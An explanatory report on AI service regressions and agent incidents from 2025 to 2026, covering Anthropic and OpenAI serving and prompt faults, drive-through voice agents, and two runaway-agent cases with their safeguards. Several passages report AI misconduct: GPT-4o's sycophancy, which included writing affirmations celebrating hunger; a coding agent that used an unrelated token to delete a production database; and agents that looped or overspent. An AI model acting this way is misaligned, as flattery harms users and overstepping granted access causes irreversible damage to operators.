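In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing to let Claude Sonnet 4 take in up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, and had configured separate servers for this. From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to those servers, which gave worse answers. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to the load balancer, the program that distributes requests among servers, and unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

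Some users were affected much more than others, because once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Agents are especially exposed to this kind of fault because they send the model a new request after every tool call. Even if only 0.8% of requests are misrouted, each independently of the others, a run of 45 requests has a 30% chance of including at least one misrouted request.

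Companies using the same model could also have had very different results depending on the platform they used. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock but stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix to its own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September, but had not yet finished on Bedrock.

### Errors in choosing the next word

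The other two faults affected how the software picks each token. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token. To exclude nonsense, the software then chooses at random from only the most probable tokens, which together usually make up 99% or 99.9% of the total probability.

On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers, which then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked a question in English got a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change. Anthropic has not published the share of requests affected, but it said a small subset of users might have seen foreign words. It now tests for unexpected characters before it installs a change.

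The third fault dates back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token. Anthropic's models are too large for one chip, so tens of chips work together to rank the tokens by probability. Parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround. On 26 August 2025 they installed a rewrite that dealt with the precision problem, and they removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed.

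But the workaround had been hiding a second bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, and a fault in the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chips, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. If a refund agent has written "refund £" and the software loses the most probable next token, "34", the agent has to continue with a less likely number.

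This bug appeared only with certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. Switching debugging tools on or off could also make it appear or disappear, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. After user reports about Opus 3, the engineers reversed the change there on 12 September. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. They also switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens, which is slightly less efficient.

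### Why the tests and notices were not enough

Anthropic had benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks by engineers and canary releases, and all of them missed the decline. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It may write a faulty line of code, see the error message and correct it, so it still passes the test. The scores also varied too much from run to run to reveal a small decline. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, which looked routine.

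Privacy rules slowed the work further, because they limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not reported. Because three faults overlapped, the reports engineers did have contradicted each other. Anthropic says examples from users helped isolate the causes. It has since developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. Live testing is particularly important for catching the routing error, because a test that bypasses the load balancer can't detect a fault in it.

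Customers had little information in the meantime. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's notice of 9 September, which said that the Sonnet 4 problem affected "a small percentage" of requests and that its impact had grown from 29 August. The 16% peak and the 30% of Claude Code users became public only with the full review. The notice also listed Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 as the models with the token-selection bug. Three days later, *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025) added Opus 3, so customers using that model would have been wrong to conclude from the first notice that the bug didn't affect them.

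### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Complaints rose again in March 2026, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes also affected Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work, and the Agent SDK, a kit that other companies use to build agents. Customers who called the model directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were unaffected. The company could immediately rule out a fault in its servers, but neither its tests nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the problems at first. Anthropic has not published what share of users each change affected.

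The first change was deliberate. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an effort setting controls how much they write. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default from high to medium, because at high effort Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible so that they could raise it, but most stayed on medium, and on 7 April it reversed the change. In this case, Anthropic had seen the loss of quality in testing but misjudged how much users would mind it.

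Anthropic writes that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is consistent with the March change only if "model" excludes the settings it runs with. Anthropic announced the new default inside the product, but a programmer who missed or didn't understand the message would have received worse answers.

The second change made Claude Code lose its earlier reasoning, which normally stays in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic also keeps a temporary copy of the processed conversation, called a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. After a long pause, the cache is gone and the system has to process everything again. On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change meant to reduce this cost by deleting old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting it at every turn for the rest of the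 session. The agent could see that it had changed a file but not why, and it became forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also kept invalidating the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

The faulty code had passed several reviews by people and software, as well as automated tests. The bug appeared only after an hour's pause, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. One of them, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and corrected it on 10 April. Afterwards they gave the faulty code to Anthropic's automatic code reviewer, which found the bug when using Opus 4.7 with all the relevant code, but missed it when using Opus 4.6. This test covered only one known bug, and Anthropic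 doesn't report how many false alarms Opus 4.7 raises on sound code.

The third change was a two-sentence instruction to shorten the output of Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. Anthropic added it to Claude Code's system prompt on 16 April, the day the model was released. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests after each removal, a method called ablation. In one test, the limit lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by about 3%. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

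The company now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It promised a longer trial period and a gradual release for changes that might trade quality for something else, and said more of its staff would use the exact version that customers have. The tests it had promised in 2025 were aimed mainly at faults in serving the model, and might not have caught a bug that appears only when a programmer returns after a break.

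### A GPT-4o update that scored well

OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in spring 2025 for a different reason, which was that retraining had made the model itself sycophantic. The update reached all ChatGPT users on 25 April, and the model flattered people and agreed with them even where this could harm them. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT wrote.

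OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

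Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's test sets, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about tone and style than flattery. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. Managers had to weigh the good results against the testers' vague unease, and they decided to release the model.

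The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied on measures such as clicks and preferences, and the training had just rewarded the model for earning clicks. A shop that judges its refund agent by customer satisfaction has the same problem, since customers rarely complain about a refund they weren't entitled to. OpenAI concludes that it should have given more weight to its testers' doubts. It has the benefit of hindsight, though, and doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

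By Sunday 27 April, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy and decided that problems with a model's behaviour can block a release even when the metrics look good. It also promised to announce small updates. It hadn't proactively announced this one because it expected the change to be subtle, so anyone who noticed a difference had to guess the reason.

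### Later regressions at OpenAI

In autumn 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's agent for programmers, was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), by Codex's leader Thibault Sottiaux ("Tibo"), describes the investigation. OpenAI moved all its staff to the same setup as outside users and removed more than 60 switches that turned features on or off. It also improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had processed it.

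The team found no single large cause. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so OpenAI retired it. A bug in token selection, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, made the model switch languages mid-sentence. More conversations were also outgrowing the model's capacity, at which point the software replaces the conversation with a summary. Tests confirmed that results got worse with each summary in a session.

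At least one fault remained, a regression that had been in Codex since a release on 1 October. Fitch, an outside developer, reported it in January 2026 in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. A security measure in the released program altered the environment variables, the settings that a program passes to other programs it starts, so tools that Codex ran could behave differently from the same tools in the user's own terminal. Fitch explains that there were no obvious error messages and that the fault appeared only on computers set up in certain ways. OpenAI's investigators had compared Codex versions from before and after that release without finding it. A fix followed the day after Fitch's report.

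A habit can carry over from one model to the next. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often, because a training signal for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality had rewarded metaphors about creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate nearly 80 times as high as elsewhere. Training then spread the habit to other modes. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but used the words even more than GPT-5.4, because its training had begun before anyone found the cause. A mention of goblins does little damage in a refund email, but a habit of giving in to persistent customers could spread in the same way and would be harder to notice.

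Suppliers don't always explain what went wrong. *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, by Editor J, reports that in May 2026 Sottiaux announced fixes for two problems that could explain about 48 hours of worse results from GPT-5.5 in Codex. OpenAI published no review, so customers never learned whether their work had been at risk. In July, Sottiaux did explain a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. In the most common pattern, according to the statement quoted by Willison (2026), the model tried to redefine the user's home folder setting to create a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This mostly happened when users had given Codex full access without a sandbox.

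In September 2026, users complained about GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人* (2026) lists the causes that Sottiaux gave. Some servers were misconfigured, which measurably lowered quality. An optional experiment with how Codex manages long conversations affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users and could make Codex stop early or reply to old messages. The remaining cause was partly that skills, which are files of instructions for particular kinds of work, had been written for earlier models. With Astra, they were used too often or kept it from checking its own results.

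OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* therefore advises developers to revise their skills, project instructions and prompts. Having to make such revisions is one reason some teams keep an old model running.

### What a customer can detect alone

A company that builds on someone else's model sees its own requests and their results. For each of Anthropic's six faults, the table lists signs that users reported or that the fault would cause, along with information that only Anthropic had.

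| Fault | Signs a customer could notice | What only Anthropic could see |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers (2025) | more failed test cases, often within the same conversation | which server handled a request, and the share misrouted |
| Wrong setting for token choice (2025) | Thai or Chinese characters in English text, code that doesn't run | the setting on its TPU servers |
| Loss of the likeliest token (2025) | a prompt that works once and fails the next time | the compiler bug and the conditions that triggered it |
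| Lower default effort (2026) | faster answers with less reasoning | the test results behind the decision |
| Lost working notes (2026) | repetition, usage limits reached early | the faulty code and the experiments that hid it |
| Word limits (2026) | shorter messages between tool calls | test results with and without each line |

Foreign characters are the easiest sign to catch, because a fixed rule can block any reply that contains them before it reaches the customer. Misrouting is much harder to catch. If 0.8% of the refund shop's 10,000 daily decisions had gone to the wrong servers, and 10% of those had been wrong instead of 1%, the shop would have had about seven extra errors a day, far too few to stand out from normal variation. If 16% had been misrouted for a whole day, it would have had 144 extra errors, and an alarm on the grader's flags would probably have gone off.

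Customers can also run their own tests. In Tao of Mac's *Notes on GPT 5.x Model Regressions* (2026), a developer asked GPT-5.3-Codex and the newer GPT-5.5 to find and repair faults in a program. Each model got the same request five times, starting from identical copies. The older model did better every time. If the two were equally good, one of them would win all five rounds about one time in 16, so the result is suggestive. But the developer judged the work by reading the changes and gave no scores. A second reader who didn't know which model wrote which version would have made the comparison more convincing.

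The same method can show whether a model has changed under an unchanged name. The shop would keep a few hundred past cases with known answers, rerun them every week and compare the results with those from earlier weeks. Unlike some of the supplier's own tests, these requests go through the supplier's live servers, including the load balancer. The shop should start each case as a new conversation and spread the cases over the day, because follow-up requests tend to stay on one server. If it can reach the same model through a second cloud service, it can also send the cases there. In August 2025, a gap between the results on Anthropic's own platform and on Bedrock would have suggested a fault in the servers. If both had declined equally, the shop would also have needed to check its own prompt and tools.

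A supplier can change more without the customer's knowledge when the supplier also wrote the scaffold. A company that called Claude through the API in March 2026, with its own system prompt and its own handling of the conversation, avoided all three Claude Code faults. A company that had built its agent with the Agent SDK may not have. Companies that write their own scaffold are still exposed to faults in the supplier's servers, and they have to find their own bugs.

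The operator and the supplier also need information from each other. The supplier can connect a bad answer to a server or a software change, but it usually can't tell whether a refund was right, and privacy rules may prevent its engineers from reading the conversation. A useful complaint therefore includes the time, the model, the supplier's request ID and an example that others can reproduce. The operator should also read status notices closely. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), from 27 November, concerns requests that failed with errors, which ordinary monitoring would have detected. The 2025 notices concerned requests that had succeeded but returned worse answers, so a customer who learned of the fault from them had to check decisions from as far back as 5 August.

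## Taking orders by voice at drive-through restaurants

An agent taking drive-through orders has to answer at once, because the customer is waiting at a loudspeaker with other cars behind. It can't hold a doubtful order for later review, as an online shop can with a refund. If the agent gets into difficulty, an employee has to take over mid-conversation. Delays and mistakes are expensive. According to PYMNTS, an outlet that covers payments and retail, McDonald's makes 70% of its US sales at the drive-through.

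### From the loudspeaker to the kitchen

When a car stops at the speaker, the system greets the driver, and speech recognition software turns the reply into text. A language model works out which items the driver wants and with what changes, such as a burger without onions. The agent then looks the items up, because menus, prices and stock differ between restaurants and from day to day. According to Fox Business' *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*, the software that Taco Bell buys from Omilia adapts to each restaurant's menu, current stock and special offers. The agent enters the order in the till system, which passes it to the kitchen, and a synthetic voice may suggest something extra. *McDonald's tests AI drive-through system in US* (Ellichipuram, 2026) describes McDonald's version, in which the order and its price appear on a screen before the voice tells the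 driver to pull ahead.

Any of these steps can go wrong without causing a software error. In a typical case from Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026), one of the company's mystery shoppers, who are paid to pose as customers, asked for chili instead of fries with a meal. The agent kept the fries and added the chili, so the shopper received and paid for an extra side. The till accepted the order because both items were on the menu.

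Employees take over when the agent can't handle a request or the customer insists on a person. Intouch Insight's *Emerging Experiences* (2025) covers 120 visits in January 2025, during which employees stepped in 26 times. In one case the agent had added five salads to the order, and an employee corrected it only after the shopper spoke up.

If the agent takes more than a second or two to reply, the driver may think the speaker is broken and start talking again. This leaves no time for a grader to read the conversation before each reply, for a slow reasoning model to reconsider an unclear request, or for a manager to approve anything. Simple rules are fast enough, such as a limit on how many drinks one customer can order without an employee. Slower checks can run after the driver finishes ordering. In Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study* (2025), drivers left with their food an average of 4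 minutes 15 seconds after placing the order. A grader could use part of that time to compare the conversation with the order and warn staff before they hand over the bag.

### Trials and rollouts since 2021

McDonald's partnered with IBM in October 2021 and tested voice ordering in about 100 restaurants, as Nation's Restaurant News reported when the chain ended the test in 2024. According to CBS News' *McDonald's ends AI drive-thru orders*, the chain wanted to find out whether the system could simplify work for staff and speed up service. ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM* mentions scores of complaints about misunderstood orders, many of them on social media. The complaints show that the system made mistakes, but they don't show how often it made them.

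Taco Bell had voice ordering at more than 100 drive-throughs in 13 states when Restaurant Business reported its plans to expand in July 2024. By August 2025 it had over 500, and the company was publicly reconsidering the system. Cyber Daily's *Taco Bell weighs up AI rollback as drive-through ordering delivers mixed results* (2025) describes inconsistent results and a customer who ordered 18,000 cups of water to force a human to take over. A limit on quantities would have caught that order immediately. Taco Bell continued to expand, and by July 2026 the system was in more than 890 restaurants across 38 states.

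Other chains are also past the trial stage. Bojangles, a fried-chicken chain, uses an agent named Bo-Linda at nearly 500 restaurants and plans to add 100 more by mid-2027. QSR Web's *Bojangles extends AI drive-thru partnership as Bo-Linda tops 1M weekly orders* (2026) reports the company's figure of a 98% success rate, which would still mean 20,000 failures a week at a million weekly orders. The burger chain Checkers & Rally's takes 1.1 million orders a month by voice agent and expects to use it at more than 360 drive-throughs by the end of March 2027. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) reports that the share of the chain's voice-agent orders that need an employee has halved since January.

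McDonald's is trying AI voice ordering again, this time with Google. In June 2026 it was testing a voice assistant, Archy, at five US restaurants, according to The Washington Times (2026), and in September it announced a US rollout from 2027. Chick-fil-A has decided against the technology. Its chief executive, Andrew Cathy, said people would continue to take its drive-through orders (Betz, 2026, *Chick-fil-A rules out AI drive-thru ordering*).

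The companies' figures are hard to compare because they measure different things, and an agent could easily reach one figure and miss the other. Reid, in *McDonald's Gives Google-Powered AI Drive-Thru a Second Chance*, reports that Archy completes 90% of orders without human intervention. PYMNTS's *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026) gives a figure of "above 90%" for accuracy and notes that nobody has audited it.

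### The people behind Presto Voice

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, took action against Presto Automation, a Californian restaurant technology company, over this kind of figure. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (January 2025), sets out the case.

Presto used to sell tablets for paying at the table. In 2021 it was preparing to go public and wanted investors to see it as an AI company, but it had no voice system of its own ready to install in restaurants. It licensed one from Hi Auto and sold it as Presto Voice. Until September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on Hi Auto's technology, though Presto called it "our technology" in company filings.

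In September 2022 Presto began to install its own system, which turned the customer's speech into text and displayed it to remote workers in places including the Philippines and India. A worker typed in the order, and the system read a confirmation back to the customer. Presto had designed the system around these workers, and it couldn't process any orders without them. The workers also made the time limit manageable because they were already following the order when a decision was needed. In June 2023 Presto began testing a more advanced version at a few restaurants, where a person still had to enter about 70% of orders.

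Presto said in five registration statements filed between October 2022 and May 2023 that Presto Voice eliminated "human order taking". In investor presentations, it reported "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at its largest customer, and "non-intervention" rates above 95%. These figures counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff, so an order typed in by a worker in Manila counted as completed without intervention.

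Several executives knew that this was misleading. In October 2022 one warned colleagues against quoting an "automation rate" to customers, because it implied that nobody was supervising the system. In January 2023 another objected that Presto was advertising its accuracy to investors when "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto corrected its statements in three filings, only after learning of the SEC's investigation. In October 2023 it disclosed that it used off-site workers. In November it said that over 70% of orders needed them. In December it explained that the 70% applied only to the few restaurants with the advanced version, and that most of the others needed off-site workers for every order. It also reported an average non-intervention rate of 85%, so the same system could score 85% by one definition and close to zero by the other.

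The SEC found that Presto had made materially false and misleading statements while it was raising money, including about $50 million in connection with its stock market listing. One of the provisions the SEC applied requires only negligence, so it did not have to prove intent to deceive. It also found that Presto had no established process for checking its filings and nobody formally responsible for their accuracy. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it to stop such violations but imposed no fine, citing Presto's poor finances and cooperation, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2025) explains.

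By then Presto had sold its assets to investors led by Remus Capital. *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix* (Mira, 2025) reports that the renamed business kept its staff, its customers and Presto Voice. The business raised another $10 million in September 2026, according to QSR Web's *Presto raises $10M to expand drive-thru Voice AI technology* (2026).

### More orders without staff, and more wrong orders

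Even a completion rate that counts every human who helps can improve while customers get worse service. In Intouch's summer 2025 study, 81% of orders were right when the agent handled them alone, and 95% were right when an employee took over. If managers at restaurants with those accuracy rates told staff to step in less often, the agent would complete more orders alone, but about 14 more orders would be wrong for every 100 that employees no longer took over.

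| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 700 orders, 133 wrong | 900 orders, 171 wrong |
| Employee takes over | 300 orders, 15 wrong | 100 orders, 5 wrong |
| Completed without staff | 70% | 90% |
| Total wrong orders | 148 | 176 |

The completion rate has gone up by 20 percentage points, and 28 more customers a day get the wrong food. The real increase would probably be larger, because the 200 orders that staff no longer take are likely to be difficult ones. Employees in the study stepped in mostly when the agent couldn't manage a special request, a question or an item that had run out. If the agent got half of those 200 orders wrong, the total would be 238. (The 95% comes from only about 25 visits, so it is a rough figure.)

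Intouch's January 2025 visits suggest that this happens in practice. The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion* gives the rate of staff intervention for each chain. It treats Bojangles' low rate as a sign of a more mature system, although Bojangles ranked last in accuracy.

| Chain (40 visits each) | Staff stepped in | Order accuracy | Shoppers who found ordering "easy & smooth" |
|---|---|---|---|
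| Bojangles | 3% | 78% | 67% |
| Taco Bell | 30% | 93% | 57% |
| Wendy's | 33% | 80% | 23% |

Forty visits are too few to be sure that the chains differ in accuracy, and Wendy's had many interventions without getting many more orders right. Still, the Bojangles row shows that a customer can have a pleasant conversation and drive away with the wrong food. Mystery shoppers also can't tell whether somebody off-site is helping the system. Bo-Linda runs on Hi Auto's technology, and Presto's executives understood in 2021 that human agents supported Hi Auto's system to some extent, though that is weak evidence of how Bo-Linda works now.

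The completion rate also depends on which visits count. In summer 2026, Intouch's shoppers made 120 visits to Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's restaurants that were supposed to have voice agents. The agent took at least part of the order on 92 visits and finished it on 77. That is 64% of all visits, down from 72% in 2025, but 84% of the visits where the agent took part, up from about 77%. A chain could therefore use the same data to report a decline or an improvement. For the same three chains, PYMNTS cites a *QSR Magazine* figure of 40% of orders completed without an employee, which matches neither rate.

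Accuracy is a better measure, but it also needs a definition. Intouch checks the food that the shopper receives, so a cook's mistake counts against the restaurant even if the agent entered the order correctly. A supplier may check only what the agent entered. By Intouch's measure, accuracy at restaurants with voice agents rose from 82.5% in 2025 to 90.8% in 2026, slightly above the 89.3% average for its main study of 13 chains. These results are encouraging, but the 90.8% appears to cover all 120 visits, including the 28 in which the agent took none of the order.

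In 2026 Intouch compared restaurants within the same three chains and found almost no difference in waiting time, at 5 minutes 14 seconds with voice agents and 5 minutes 15 seconds in the main study. In 2025 restaurants with voice agents had served customers about 20 seconds faster than the study average, but that average included chains with different menus and much slower service.

Agents seem to be better at selling. Shoppers heard a suggestion to buy something extra on 79% of visits in 2026, about 20 percentage points more than in the main study at the same chains. Sales per order go up when customers accept, but also when the agent charges for a side dish nobody wanted, as in the case of the chili and fries. A chain that tracks sales per order therefore also needs to check refunds and complaints.

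As with the refund agent, checking a random sample by hand gives a more reliable error rate. The sample should include orders that staff took over, and the restaurant should report those separately. Otherwise the agent's error rate will appear to fall whenever staff take over more of its difficult orders.

### What the chains, customers and staff report

The chains argue that voice agents relieve employees of a tiring job. PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026) describes the dinner rush, when one worker takes orders by headset from a line of cars and repeats them over the road noise. McDonald's expects Archy to free up at least 50 hours of work per restaurant each week. The agent at Checkers & Rally's can follow a driver who switches from English to Spanish mid-order, which not every employee can do.

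Customers' reactions are mixed. In Intouch's 2026 visits, overall satisfaction at the restaurants with voice agents was 94%, about the same as in the main study, but nearly three in ten shoppers had to repeat part of their order, and 22% found the agent difficult to deal with. Intouch pays its shoppers to complete the visit, so its results don't include people who would have driven off. Fortune (2026) reports that in a wider survey of consumers by the research firm Metrigy, only about 22% preferred dealing with AI agents, while businesses believed the figure was around 40%. The share who preferred agents rose by more than four percentage points between the first and second quarters of 2026.

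The evidence about staff comes mainly from their employers. Taco Bell says that its restaurants with voice agents keep their workers longer than those without. The agents may have made headset work easier, but the restaurants that got them first may also have had better managers or higher pay already. Taco Bell could test this by comparing the change in staff turnover at each restaurant after it installed the agent with the change over the same period at similar restaurants still waiting for one. Some of the technology is also used to monitor staff. Burger King is testing AI headsets that detect key words as a sign of how friendly employees are, and told Fortune (2026) that this is one of many signals for managers.

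## Stopping an agent in time: a runaway accounting agent and a deleted database

An employee at a drive-through can hear a voice agent get an order wrong and take over. Agents that work inside a company's computer systems often run with nobody watching, and some of their actions take effect faster than a person could react. Two incidents reported in 2026, a runaway loop and a deleted database, required quite different safeguards.

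### An accounting agent in a loop

*AI risk and resilience* (2026), by Google's security firm Mandiant, describes an unnamed global financial company whose agent looked for anomalies in its accounting ledger and tried to resolve them. Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) retells the case and discusses the missing safeguards.

The agent came to a record with a corrupted null value. A null marks an empty field, and programs that expect a number there often fail. The agent called a formatting tool on the record, but the tool failed. The agent then tried one correction after another, with nothing to end the loop. In under an hour, with no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 paid calls to other programs and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges. It also disrupted live transactions, because it could write directly to the company's billing databases.

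That is at least 250 calls a minute, at an average cost of about $3.33 each. A model working through one conversation rarely makes four calls a second, so the agent may have been running several attempts at once. If so, the limit needed to cover the whole task, because the agent could have got around a limit on each attempt by starting another.

The scaffold can enforce several such limits. It can count the calls and refuse the 51st. It can also check whether a tool call repeats an earlier one, although an agent that changes a detail each time will get past a check for identical calls. Counting consecutive failures of the same tool is more robust. For a spending cap, the scaffold calculates the most the next call could cost, reserves that amount from the task's budget, and refuses the call if too little is left. All parallel attempts must draw on the same budget, or ten of them could each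 spend the last $10.

The table roughly estimates what each limit would have saved if the agent had spread its calls and costs evenly over an hour. The thresholds are invented.

| What ends the run | Calls made | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same tool fails five times in a row | 5 | 1 second | $17 |
| Limit of 50 calls per task | 50 | 12 seconds | $167 |
| Spending cap of $500 | 150 | 36 seconds | $500 |
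| Alert at $1,000, and an engineer stops the agent ten minutes later | 2,800 | 11 minutes | $9,300 |
| Nobody intervenes for an hour | 15,000 | 1 hour | $50,000 |

The limit on failures costs the least, but it works only if the developers foresaw this kind of problem. It also won't stop an agent that loops while all its calls succeed. The spending cap stops any expensive loop, whatever the cause, so it makes sense to have both.

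In practice, the alert in the table could come even later, because cloud billing data is delayed. *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, published by InfoQ, reports that Amazon's billing data can lag up to 24 hours behind actual use, and that its budget tools rely on the same data. In one case, an operator gave an agent full access to an Amazon cloud account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyist computer network. The agent rented five large servers, then repeated its setup and duplicated them. The hobbyists estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job. The operator found out a day later, from a card charge of $6,531, which Amazon later reduced to $1,894.

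When an agent asks to start a server, Amazon logs the request within minutes, so an alert on the request comes much sooner than an alert on its cost. A customer can also block an account from starting large servers at all, which is better because the agent's request then fails without anyone having to respond to an alert.

After a halt, the agent should leave the record alone and pass it to a person. Churchill, who runs a group of unattended agents, makes every job end as shipped, blocked or killed, so none can run indefinitely. An accountant could have looked at the faulty record the next morning. The company could also have allowed its agent only to propose corrections, not apply them. The loop would still have cost money, but the agent could not have changed the billing databases.

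### PocketOS loses its database

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the programming tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the test copy of the system, when it ran into a mismatch in its credentials. It tried to solve this by deleting a volume, the storage unit that holds a database, at the hosting company Railway.

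The agent needed a token for this, a string of characters that a program sends to prove it may make a request. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says Railway never warned him that it could also delete data. The agent sent a single deletion request, and Railway's system deleted the production database's volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

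Crane was watching the agent at the time, according to The Guardian's *Claude AI Agent’s Confession After Deleting a Firm’s Entire Database* (2026). That didn't help, because a person needs several seconds to read a command and understand what it will do. Stopping the agent after it had sent the request would not have cancelled the deletion either.

Within ten minutes Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X. The backups Railway offered its customers were in the same volume as the data and were deleted with it. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Newer customers were missing from the old backup, but the payment system kept billing them. More than 30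 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and it restored the database from them on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Cooper and Crane as saying that this took 30 minutes once they were in touch with each other. By then, the rental firms had been without their current data for about two days. Railway's statement on the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that PocketOS got all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) also describes the recovery as apparently complete.

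Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it replied "I guessed instead of verifying". A model produces such an answer afterwards, from the text of the conversation, so the answer may not describe what led to the action, although news reports called it a confession. It is more useful as a reminder of what was in the prompt. The agent quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a program that stores versions of code, unless the user asks for them. The deletion was a web request to Railway and did not involve git, so the agent could have followed that rule and still deleted the database. Crane concludes that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the systems it acts on have to enforce the limits.

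### Narrower credentials

Crane and Railway agree that the token gave access to far more than web domains, but disagree about whether Crane could have had a narrower one. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. According to Abdelwahab, this token covered the whole account, but Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, and the page for creating them didn't make it obvious which to choose.

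A narrower token might not have saved the database. The narrower kinds Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, and Crane would presumably have needed one for the production environment, where the database was, to manage the live service's domains. He needed a token that was also restricted by operation, so that it could change domains but not delete storage. Amazon also blamed access controls for an outage that involved its own coding agent.

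Expiry dates help with forgotten tokens. An agent that finds a one-hour token in a file a month later can't use it, though an agent that finds it after ten minutes still can. Railway now recommends connecting agents through a service that issues short-lived tokens, lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach and offers a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool or find an old token elsewhere on the computer, so Abdelwahab's claim that an agent can't go rogue through this service goes too far. The agent should run in a sandbox that contains only the files and credentials it needs for the task. Crane's agent was working on the test copy, so it needed no access to production.

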